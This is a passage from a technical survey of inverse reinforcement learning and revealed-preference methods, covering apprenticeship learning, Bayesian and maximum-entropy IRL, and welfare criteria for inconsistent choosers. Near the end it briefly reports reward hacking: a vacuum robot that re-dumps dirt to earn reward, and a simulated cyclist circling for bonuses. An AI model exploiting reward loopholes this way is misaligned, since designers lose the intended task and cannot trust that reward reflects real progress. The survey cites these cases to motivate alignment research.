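If the reward is so hard to pin down, perhaps a learner can do without it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were interested in tasks such as driving. A driver trades off safe distances, speed, a preference for certain lanes and much else, and although they could drive competently themselves, they did not believe they could write down the weights. They assumed only that the observer could list the features that matter. If φ(s) gives each of k features a value between 0 and 1 in state s, the true reward is

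R(s) = w · φ(s)

for some unknown weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

Let μ(π) be the total of each feature that a policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. They are a compressed form of the occupancy measure, with one number per feature in place of one per state and action, and they determine the policy's value:

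J(π) = w · μ(π)

If the apprentice's feature totals μ(π) are within distance ε of the demonstrator's totals μ_E, the values of their policies differ by at most ε, whichever weights in the class are the true ones.

To find such a policy, the algorithm builds up a list of candidates:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
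3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, since it guesses a reward that the demonstrator might be pursuing, though the guess need not be right. When the algorithm stops, for any weights in the class, at least one candidate scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. Some mixture of the candidates then has feature totals within ε of hers. The apprentice carries out the mixture by choosing one candidate at random at the start and following it throughout.

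Progress comes from step 4. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the weights point from the apprentice's current totals towards the demonstrator's. The best policy for those weights goes at least as far in that direction as the demonstrator, so mixing it in brings the apprentice's totals closer to hers. This argument requires the apprentice to plan optimally, but the demonstrator's policy only has to be one that the apprentice could in principle have followed. Abbeel and Ng say that it may help to think of the demonstrator as optimal, but that they do not require it. They describe her as trying, perhaps without success, to maximise her reward, though the proof does not rely on this either.

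The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice comes within ε of the demonstrator's value if it sees at least

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With 100 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, where the total reward can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, this comes to about 166,000 demonstrations. The bound gives a number that is always enough, and far fewer may do. In Abbeel and Ng's tests on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, the apprentice came close to the demonstrator after only a few demonstrations, whereas methods that copied her actions directly needed many more.

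The guarantee does require the true reward to lie in the assumed class. If the features omit part of the reward, the loss grows gradually with the size of the omission. When the omitted part is worth at most ρ per step in either direction, the apprentice could lose up to ρ at each step while the demonstrator gains as much, so the gap between them can widen by up to 2ρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.05, that is 10 out of a maximum total of 100. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is fair for small omissions, but even these add up over long horizons. The theorems also assume that the apprentice knows the transition probabilities and will act in the environment where it observed the demonstrator.

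Their second experiment shows that an algorithm guaranteed to match the demonstrator can also reproduce bad behaviour. One of the two researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which mainly aimed to avoid collisions, and "nasty", which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, a person examined the candidate policies and picked one for each style. The apprentice reproduced all five styles. In the nasty style, its average score on the collision feature was 0.133, slightly higher than the demonstrator's 0.117.

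The apprentice learned to drive like the nasty driver, which was the right result if she wanted to hit cars but the wrong one if she was trying to drive safely and was very bad at it.

### Syed and Schapire: when the apprentice can do better

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire objected that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matches the demonstrator's feature totals, so its performance stays close to hers even when hers is poor. They proposed an apprentice that could outperform her, but this requires the observer to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. Once the observer flips the signs of the bad features, every true weight is assumed to be zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1.

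They set this up as a game between the apprentice, who chooses a policy or a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent who then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v⋆ = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

Moving first looks like a handicap for the apprentice. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order makes no difference in a game of this kind. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the apprentice could answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. So v⋆ is never negative. With enough demonstrations and enough computation, Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds a ψ for which, with high probability,

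J(ψ) ≥ J(π_E) + v⋆ − ε

When some policy gets more of every feature than the demonstrator does, v⋆ is positive, and the apprentice outperforms her without knowing how she weighs the features.

The algorithm begins with equal weights on all features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight from features where the apprentice compares well with the demonstrator to those where it compares badly, and computes a new policy. After enough rounds, it returns an even mixture of these policies. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The number of demonstrations needed also grows with log k. In the earlier example with 100 features, ignoring other sources of error, it falls from about 166,000 to about 15,000. Syed and Schapire thought that their analysis of the number of demonstrations would apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as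 well.

They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate. The new method's apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. A second demonstrator drove as fast as possible, ignored collisions and had 1.1 per second. Since no apprentice could beat her on speed, the opponent could put all the weight on speed and hold v⋆ to zero, so the theorem did not guarantee any improvement. The apprentice still cut collisions to 0.5 per second without slowing down.

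The apprentice avoided collisions because the researchers had supplied the signs of the features, not because it learned to from the driver, who sought collisions out. When Syed and Schapire ran their algorithm with no demonstrator at all, it again drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. They point out that an observer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but this forces v⋆ to zero, and the apprentice goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

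The result serves the bad driver only if the researchers were right about what she valued. If she enjoyed crashing, their assumption about signs was false, and the apprentice replaced her values with theirs. Most people would welcome that on a real road. But when a driver has a less extreme preference, such as for long scenic routes, an observer who assumes that shorter is always better will "correct" choices that were not mistakes.

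### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, also writing in 2007, thought it a mistake to look for a single reward function at all. Their observer starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it as the demonstrator acts. For this she needs to know how probable the behaviour is under each reward function. They used the Boltzmann formula:

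P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ exp(αQ⋆(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Zᵢ

The product runs over the observed pairs of state and action, Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the actions available in state sᵢ add up to 1, and α plays the same role as the earlier β. The formula assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her reward rather than exploring, and that her policy does not change over time.

This removes the worst of the degeneracy. For the woman in the garden, the difference in Q⋆ between her action and the alternative is γ(R(B) − R(A)) at every step. Set γ = 0.5 and α = 1, and suppose she goes in and then stays for nine more periods. If she does not care where she is, each of these ten choices has a probability of ½, and the whole record has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the house is worth 4 more to her than the garden, the probability is about 28%. Indifference fitted the record perfectly under the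 assumption of optimality, but it now makes the record nearly 300 times less likely than this preference does. A larger difference would fit even better, so the record alone sets no upper limit on how much she prefers the house, and any limit has to come from the prior.

Ng and Russell's selection rule amounts to a hidden prior of this kind. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which treats large rewards as unlikely. They also suggest a uniform prior for an observer who is "completely agnostic about the prior". This differs from agnostic learning, because the observer favours no reward function in advance but still assumes a specific model of how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions.

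An apprentice with a posterior over reward functions must choose a policy without knowing which function is correct. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it should average the functions, weighting each by its probability, and act optimally for that average. Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, this maximises expected value and minimises expected regret. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the apprentice serves the demonstrator's values as well as the evidence allows, which may require acting differently from her.

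The condition matters. Suppose an observer thinks the direct train is equally likely to be worth 2 to the commuter, so that she should change trains, or 3, so that she is right to go direct. The average is 2.5, at which the two routes are equally good. He then watches her go direct ten mornings in a row. With α = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the direct train a probability of about 38% each morning if it is worth 2, as before. If it is worth 3, Q⋆ is 6 for the direct train and 3 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3) = 5.4 for the route with a change, a gap of 0.6, so the probability is about 65%. Each direct trip multiplies the odds that she is choosing well by about 1.7, and after ten mornings they are over 200 to 1. If she goes direct because she has never looked at the timetable, he will be confidently wrong, and watching her for longer will only make him more confident.

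Ramachandran and Amir tested their method against Ng and Russell's on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator was a learning program stopped before it became optimal, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann formula. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately and led to better policies, which is some evidence that it tolerates a slightly wrong model of the human. But both demonstrators were fairly close to optimal, and neither represented a person who keeps making the same mistake.

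### Maximum entropy and the Pittsburgh taxis

Feature matching did not determine which mixture of policies the apprentice should use, because many different mixtures can have the same feature totals when the demonstrator is not optimal. If a driver spends half of every journey in the left lane and half in the right, an apprentice who tosses a coin before each journey and then stays in one lane throughout will match the driver's totals on average. The two have the same value under any reward in the class, but the apprentice's policy poorly predicts where the driver will be in five minutes.

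Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict drivers as well as match them. They turned to a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to as little as possible beyond the match. If each action has a certain outcome, that distribution has the form

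P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f_ζ lists its total features, θ lists the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more so.

The method chooses the θ that makes the observed paths most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between the demonstrator's average features and the model's, so the search stops when the two match. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, and the apprentice performs as well as the demonstrator whatever her true weights are. The apprentice also has a single policy to follow, so it doesn't have to pick one at random from several.

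The maximum-entropy formula resembles the Boltzmann formula in Bayesian IRL but compares whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first junction offers route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A driver who is Boltzmann-rational at each junction takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. On the return journey the splits come in a different order, so the junction-by-junction model may give the same routes different probabilities, although the driver's tastes have not changed.

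To test the model, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They described each path by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted one set of weights for all the drivers to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403, with the origin and destination given.

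| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Boltzmann at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights under which the observed route clearly beats the alternatives, and does not produce probabilities. The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. Its predicted routes were only slightly better than those of the junction-by-junction model, but it typically made the driver's actual route almost three times as probable, if the logarithms are natural. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, also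 from 2008, the same team used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and, from a partly completed journey, the destination.

These are tests of prediction, but Ziebart and colleagues also proposed using the learned weights to recommend routes, which requires more than accurate prediction. Taxi drivers know their city well, so imitating them is probably good advice for most motorists. Still, the study did not check whether a driver would have been happier with the model's top-ranked route than with the one she took.

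### Prediction without a true model

The maximum-entropy model predicts well under one condition, which has nothing to do with how people choose. Suppose a driver can take three routes to the station, which have zero, one and two left turns respectively. The observer knows only that she averages 4/7 of a left turn per trip. Of the distributions with that average, the one with the greatest entropy gives the routes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so each extra left turn halves the probability.

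Log-loss is a standard way to score such forecasts. It equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The loss is log₂(7/4), or about 0.81, for the route with no left turns, and each left turn adds exactly 1. The average loss is therefore about 0.81 plus the driver's average number of left turns. She averages 4/7 of a left turn per trip, which makes the average loss about 1.38. Both averages are the same whether she is Boltzmann-rational or takes the route without left turns on five trips in seven and the one with two left turns on the other two, because it passes her mother's house.

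The same is true in general. If the demonstrator's paths really come from some distribution P with average features f̄, the forecaster's expected log-loss is

−Σ P(ζ) log P_θ(ζ) = log Z(θ) − θ · f̄

The right-hand side depends on P only through f̄, so the loss is the same for every demonstrator with those averages.

The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any forecast based on the feature averages. Suppose the driver chooses her three routes with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Then the maximum-entropy forecast is right, and any other forecast has an average log-loss above 1.38, because average log-loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. A forecaster who had guessed about the mother, and gave the route with one left turn no chance, would have an infinite log-loss the first time the driver took it. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid gave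 a general theory of this worst-case property in 2004.

The guarantee is agnostic in the sense of learning theory, although Ziebart and colleagues derived their model from the idea that drivers pursue rewards. It holds even if the true distribution over paths does not have the assumed form. The weights θ that match the averages also give the smallest expected log-loss in the class. They correspond to the best rule in the papaya example and, like that rule, may not be very good. A forecaster who knew about the driver's visits to her mother would have an expected log-loss of only about 0.86 per trip.

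The guarantee requires the averages to be the same in the observed and predicted trips. The observer also has to estimate them from a finite sample, though Ziebart and colleagues note that the bounds on the resulting error grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. In this form, the guarantee holds only where the outcomes of actions are certain. The 2008 model handles chance with an approximation that works when randomness has little effect on behaviour. In 2010 Ziebart, J. Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey replaced it with maximum causal entropy, in which present choices cannot depend on future chance events, and proved the worst-case guarantee for that setting. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Its choice probabilities have the same form as those Rust used for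 Harold Zurcher.

Even so, θ need not describe what the driver wants. In the example, θ penalises every left turn. If she wants to go past her mother's house, she may not mind left turns at all, and a navigation system that chose a route with two fewer of them would take her down the wrong street.

### Where the demonstrator has to be optimal

Ng and Russell's method needs the demonstrator to be optimal, because otherwise the true reward can fall outside the set from which they choose. Ramachandran and Amir instead assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes in a particular pattern, and their results depend on that pattern. The other three methods use optimality only as motivation, and their proofs hold even for a demonstrator who plans badly.

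| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | Output | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell (2000) | Optimal | One reward function from the feasible set | None of the three; the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the chosen reward, which may not be hers |
| Abbeel and Ng (2004) | Her reward is a weighted sum of known features; she need not be optimal | A policy, usually a mixture | Performing as well as she does, to within ε |
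| Syed and Schapire (2007) | As for Abbeel and Ng, with the sign of each feature known | A mixture of policies | Performing at least as well as she does, to within ε, and better where v⋆ is positive |
| Ramachandran and Amir (2007) | Boltzmann-rational, with a reward drawn from a known prior | A probability distribution over reward functions | Serving what she values as well as the evidence allows, if the prior and the Boltzmann formula are right |
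| Ziebart and colleagues (2008) | For prediction, stable feature averages; for performance, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features | Reward weights and a distribution over paths | Predicting her with the smallest worst-case log-loss; performing as well as she does |

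## 2006–2014: Learning from choices that may be inconsistent

Ziebart and colleagues could forecast a taxi driver's route without knowing why she chose it. A shop could try to forecast a customer's purchases in the same way, using the utility function that Afriat's theorem constructs from her receipts. That function fits every past purchase if any increasing utility function does, but it may not predict future ones well. It contains one expression for each visit, so it gets more complicated as the record gets longer. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) that functions of this kind tend to overfit, meaning they capture the accidents of one record along with the patterns that will recur.

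Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, were the first to treat forecasting purchases as a PAC learning problem. Each day's prices and budget come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the buyer chooses the bundle she likes best within that budget. An observer sees her purchases on some of these days and must forecast what she will buy on new days from the same distribution. Beigman and Vohra proved that if the observer assumes only that her utility function is increasing and concave, no finite number of days guarantees a useful forecast.

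Suppose the soup and ice cream kiosk now sells both by weight, and our customer spends 2 on each visit. On one price list both goods cost 1. Every other list comes from this one by repeatedly doubling one price and halving the other, giving (½, 2) and (2, ½), then (¼, 4) and (4, ¼), and so on. Whatever the prices, she spends either 1.2 on soup and 0.8 on ice cream or the other way round. A bundle she buys under one list would cost at least 2.2 under any other, so she never reveals a preference between bundles from different lists. Her record therefore satisfies GARP whichever way she chooses on each list, and some increasing, concave utility function fits it. If there are a million equally likely lists, an observer who has seen her choices on 1,000 of them will nearly always face a new one next, and he can predict her choice there no better than by tossing a coin.

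The observer can forecast the buyer's purchases if he can also assume some limit on how abruptly they change, and Beigman and Vohra gave a condition of this kind. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, got a more hopeful result by letting the number of observations needed depend on the buyer, whereas PAC learning requires one number for all buyers. They assumed that her preferences are smooth and that the observed bundles eventually come close to every possible bundle. Then, for any two bundles, a finite record will reveal which she prefers, unless she is indifferent between them. But a record of any given length leaves some pairs undecided, and an observer who does not know her preferences cannot tell in advance how many observations he will need.

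### Buyers with linear utility

Zadimoghaddam and Roth wanted sample sizes that an observer could calculate, so they assumed much more about the buyer. In their simplest case each good has a fixed worth to her per unit:

U(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d

There are d goods, she can buy any fraction of a unit of each, and one unit is the most she can have.

Such a buyer buys goods in order of value per unit of price, highest first, until her money runs out. Suppose a shop has a kilo each of coffee, bread and cheese, which are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to her. The prices are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and her budget is 0.6. The value per unit of price is therefore 1 for coffee, 1.5 for bread and 0.5 for cheese. She buys all the bread for 0.2 and spends the other 0.4 on coffee, which gets her 0.8 of a kilo. Her bundle is (0.8, 1, 0), with a total value of 0.7.

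An observer can use this purchase to bound the ratios between her values. She took more bread than coffee, so bread must give her at least as much value for money, and a kilo of bread must be worth at least 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as much to her as a kilo of coffee. (The true ratio is 0.6.) She took more coffee than cheese, so a kilo of coffee must be worth at least 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as much as a kilo of cheese. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the ratio for each pair of goods and tightens them with every purchase. To forecast, it picks any set of values that satisfies all the bounds.

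The forecast can be wrong only on a day when some pair's price ratio falls in the gap between that pair's bounds. There are fewer than d² pairs, so if the day's ratio falls in each gap with a probability of at most about ε/d², the forecast is wrong on at most about a fraction ε of days. Narrowing every gap that far takes roughly d²/ε observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zadimoghaddam and Roth also noted that the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to d, which left a wide range between the lower and upper bounds.

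### Forecasting as classification

Balcan and colleagues closed most of that range in 2014 by treating the forecast as a classification problem, like predicting whether a papaya tastes good but with a bundle as the label. The learner can ignore most bundles. A linear buyer who can't afford everything has a best bundle that uses up her budget and includes a partial amount of at most one good. In the shop, five bundles meet this description:

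| Coffee, bread, cheese | Value to her |
|---|---|
| (0.8, 1, 0) | 0.70 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.65 |
| (1, 0, 0.25) | 0.55 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0, 1) | 0.40 |

The buyer scores each bundle of goods by a weighted sum of its quantities, where the weights are her unknown values. She buys the highest-scoring bundle she can afford. The function from prices and budget to the bundle she buys is therefore a linear classifier with only d weights, one for each good.

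The learner looks for weights w under which every bundle that she bought beats the alternatives. Balcan and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the weights that separate right labels from wrong ones by the widest margin:

minimise ‖w‖ subject to w · (bundle bought) − w · (any other candidate) ≥ 1, for every purchase

With many goods, there may be too many candidate bundles to check one by one. But if the bundle she bought beats the runner-up by 1, it beats all the others by at least as much, so the learner only needs to find the runner-up. Balcan and colleagues prove that the runner-up always differs from the best bundle by moving money from one good to one other. In the shop example, this means spending 0.1 less on bread and 0.1 more on coffee. A computer can find the runner-up in time proportional to d, which makes the method efficient.

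The number of observations that the method needs grows at most in proportion to

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

and Balcan and colleagues show that every method needs a number at least proportional to

((d − 1) + log(1/δ))/ε

The argument for the lower bound uses hypothetical days on which the budget is 1, coffee and one other good each cost 1, and everything else costs 10. The buyer chooses between coffee and the other good, and her choice reveals nothing about how she would choose on a day when a different good was cheap. With d goods there are d − 1 of these comparisons. The learner has to see most of them, so it needs more observations if they come up only rarely. With 100 goods and an error of 1%, and ignoring constants, the earlier bound is about 14 million observations and the new upper bound is about 46,000.

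The same technique works for some other buyers, including those who value each additional unit of a good less, if the learner knows the quantities at which the value changes. A seller who can choose the prices learns much faster. He can keep the buyer's budget so low that she can afford only her favourite good, then raise or lower the price of one good until she switches, and repeat for each of the others. If she wants goods only in fixed proportions, such as flour and eggs for a recipe, a single purchase reveals her whole utility function.

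### When some purchases do not fit

All of these bounds assume that the buyer has a utility function of the stated form and always acts on it. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a person may sometimes act irrationally, against her actual preferences. Their method extends to this case because it relies on a compression scheme, which consists of two procedures. The first selects d purchases from any record that fits a linear utility function. The second uses only those d purchases to construct a rule that correctly predicts every purchase in the record.

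A rule that depends on so few purchases is unlikely to overfit. There are at most about mᵈ ways to pick d of the m purchases, so the scheme can produce only that many rules. The purchases it did not pick serve as a fresh test. If a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of days, its chance of predicting the other m − d purchases correctly is at most (1 − ε) raised to the power m − d. Even multiplied by the number of possible rules, this quickly becomes tiny as m grows.

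Now suppose that the best linear utility function gives the wrong bundle on 10% of days, so η = 0.1. In a record of 1,000 purchases, about 900 fit that function. The learner finds the largest part of the record that fits any linear function, compresses that part to d purchases and constructs a rule from them. This rule gets at least about 900 purchases right. Because there are only about mᵈ possible rules, with high probability every rule's error on the record is close to its error on new days, and the difference shrinks roughly as √(d log m / m). With enough data, the learner's rule has an error of at most η + ε, as agnostic learning requires.

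The argument holds whatever the pattern of the exceptions, whether they are random slips or happen every time coffee is on sale. The assumption is therefore much weaker than Boltzmann rationality.

In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues give the number of observations as at most proportional to

(d log(d/ε) + 1/δ)/ε²

(The argument above gives log(1/δ) where the paper has 1/δ, which matters only if the required confidence is extremely high.) With 100 goods and ε at 1%, the number rises from about 46,000 to about 9 million, again leaving out constants and the term in δ.

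The learner also can no longer rely on the efficient algorithm. The support vector machine requires every purchase in the record to score higher than its alternatives, and if one purchase contradicts the others, there may be no weights that satisfy all the constraints. To work out which purchases to discard, the learner could try every set of d purchases, construct a rule from each and keep the rule that makes the fewest errors on the record. For three goods and 1,000 purchases there are about 166 million sets, which a computer could manage, but for 100 goods the search is infeasible. Balcan and colleagues do not claim an efficient method for the agnostic case, and Kearns and colleagues' evidence that agnostic learning is intractable even for simple rules gives reason not to expect one.

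The guarantee can also be vacuous. The agnostic version counts any forecast that differs from the actual purchase as an error, however small the difference. Suppose the shopper always buys a sliver of cheese for variety, so that her bundle is (0.79, 1, 0.0125) instead of (0.8, 1, 0). No linear utility function would predict this bundle. If she did something similar every day, η would be 1, and the learner could get every forecast wrong and still satisfy the bound.

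A small η doesn't mean that the buyer is choosing well, either. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization*, which studies merchants who learn from their customers' purchases, mentions people with poor self-control who spend all their spare money at the local liquor store. A very simple utility function might predict such a customer's purchases without error, but he may regret every one of them. Others can even use an accurate forecast against him. Zadimoghaddam and Roth introduce their problem with a market researcher who wants to predict "(and therefore optimally exploit)" a consumer's behaviour.

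### A welfare criterion for inconsistent choosers

To help a person whose choices conflict, one could treat some of them as mistakes and try to work out what she really wants, but this requires a theory of her mistakes. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel looked for a way to do without such a theory. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; published in a journal in 2009), they proposed that choices should guide judgements of welfare simply because they are the person's choices, whether or not they reflect some underlying objective.

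They describe each situation by a set of options and an ancillary condition, such as the order of items on a menu, which may affect what a person chooses but should not matter to someone choosing for her. To decide whether something is an ancillary condition, they suggest asking whether it would change if someone else made the choice. If a friend orders her lunch, she no longer sees the menu, but she still eats in the same weather, so the menu's order is an ancillary condition and the weather is not. Soup on a cold day and soup on a hot day therefore count as different options, and she can choose soup on cold days and ice cream on hot ones without being inconsistent.

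Their criterion, written P*, is:

x P* y if, in every situation where both x and y are available, she does not choose y

Suppose our customer chooses between soup and ice cream by taking whichever the menu lists first, but never takes the day-old sandwich when either is available. Soup and ice cream both rank above the sandwich, and neither ranks above the other. Her friend should not bring her the sandwich, but the criterion doesn't determine which of the other two he should bring.

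None of this requires her to maximise anything. Bernheim and Rangel assume only that every finite set of options comes up in at least one situation and that she always chooses something. These assumptions rule out cycles in the ranking. Suppose a were ranked above b, b above c, and c above a. If she were offered all three, each option would be ruled out by the one ranked above it, so she would choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. A person who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a when offered them in pairs violates the usual axioms, but she must still choose something when offered all three. If she chooses a, then neither a nor c is ranked above the other, so the ranking has no cycle.

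P* also never ranks another available option above the one she chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no criterion with this property ranks more pairs than P*. If P* does not rank x above y, then she chose y in some situation where x was available, so a criterion that ranked x above y would lack the property.

### How much remains unranked

The definition requires that she never choose y, so a single exception removes a ranking. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses every available option with some probability above zero. If we count everything she might choose, P* ranks no options for her, even if she makes the better choice 99 times in 100.

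Less random behaviour can leave many pairs unranked too. Suppose a number that our customer has just seen affects how much she wants ice cream, so that her utility is soup + c × ice cream, where c can be anything from 1 to 3. Six soups and one ice cream are better for her than two of each whatever number she saw, since 6 + c is greater than 2 + 2c for every c below 4. But four soups and one ice cream are better than two of each only when c is below 2, so P* does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a case, based loosely on an experiment, of someone who takes strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. P* then does not rank strawberry jam against no jam. They accept that the ranking can be extremely incomplete when choices conflict badly, and show that it approaches the standard one as the conflicts become small.

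Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons to be cautious about filling the gaps by ignoring rare exceptions. How rare an exception is depends on how we count situations, and a person may choose best under unusual conditions, such as when someone has explained the options properly.

In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) applied P* and a similar criterion to standard laboratory and field data and found that these gaps usually left little ambiguity about what each person should select. Some of this may reflect the limited number of situations in any data set, since leaving situations out can only add rankings. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the paper's early version reported that P* gave no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice but precise guidance for most of the observed patterns, inconsistencies included.

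A learned forecast cannot easily replace observed choices here. The criterion depends on what the person would choose in every relevant situation, and a forecasting rule that is wrong on 5% of days may miss exceptions that would remove a ranking, or predict exceptions that would never happen.

### Consistent mistakes

The main objection to the criterion concerns people whose choices do not conflict. The commuter takes the direct train every morning when she could take the other route. The criterion therefore ranks the direct train above changing trains, even if she wants to save time and has never looked at the timetable to learn that changing is faster. Bernheim and Rangel do not assume that she chooses optimally, but when choices are this consistent, their criterion gives the same ranking as that assumption would.

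Other economists conclude that a model of the distortion is necessary. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has underlying preferences and that some cognitive process distorts them differently in different circumstances. An observer who knows how the process works can use the distorted choices to narrow down those preferences. But this again relies on a model of the person, which may be wrong. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the broader project of treating inconsistent decisions as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have wanted if nothing had distorted her reasoning.

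Bernheim and Rangel's own answer is to leave some choices out. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. These pedestrians do not understand what they are choosing between, so Bernheim and Rangel would disregard that choice and look at what the pedestrians do when they notice the traffic. They would accept evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or a simple test of what someone knew, to show that she had failed to take in the relevant information. They would not discard a choice merely because it seems unwise.

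This works best when the person has misunderstood a fact. Suppose instead that a man orders a salad on Sunday for Friday's lunch, but on Friday would rather have cake, and that he understands both options on both days. Asking him on Sunday which choice should count only produces another choice made in advance, and there is no obvious reason to trust it more than the one he makes with the cake in front of him. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the salad and the cake unranked unless someone could show that he had failed to process information on one of the days.

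A few questions might establish that the commuter knows nothing about the other route, and we could then leave out her choices between the two. But she has made no better-informed choice to replace them. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. For the commuter, we might use the choices of another passenger who has read the timetable, but that passenger may mind waiting on a platform less than she does.

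## 2014–2018: The proposal to learn human values from behaviour, and the problem of mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel wanted to guide anyone who has to choose on another person's behalf. In the mid-2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, took up the same problem for machines. Several proposed that a machine should learn what people value by watching what they do.

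The proposal started from the fact that people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect bonuses had exploited a similar loophole. A designer can close such loopholes one at a time when the task is cleaning a floor, but nobody knows how many there are when the goal is as broad as making people's lives go well.

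Records of behaviour are plentiful. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans mention the trillions of data points in Facebook's logs, along with YouTube videos, history books and literature. Nobody has to label this material for a particular task. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which restated the case for IRL in 2025, calls IRL the only self-supervised way to learn a reward function. IRL can therefore draw on far more data than methods that need people to rate or compare a system's outputs.

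Much of this data is hard to use, though. A film of two pilots flying a plane jumps forward in time and does not separate the pilots' situation from their actions, which may be as small as a nod or a nudge of the controls. Facebook's logs are tidier because they can pair each page with the click that followed, but they cover only what computer users do online. They might record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she was preparing for. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that IRL needs curated data, so the usable supply is much smaller than it first appears.

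A reward function can also apply to situations in which nobody's behaviour has been recorded. If the commuter's direct line closes, a system that has only copied her has no example to follow, but one that has inferred how she weighs lost minutes against missed connections can rank the remaining routes. Machines will often lack examples to copy, because they can do things that people cannot, and most of the actions in films and books are ones that no software will ever perform.

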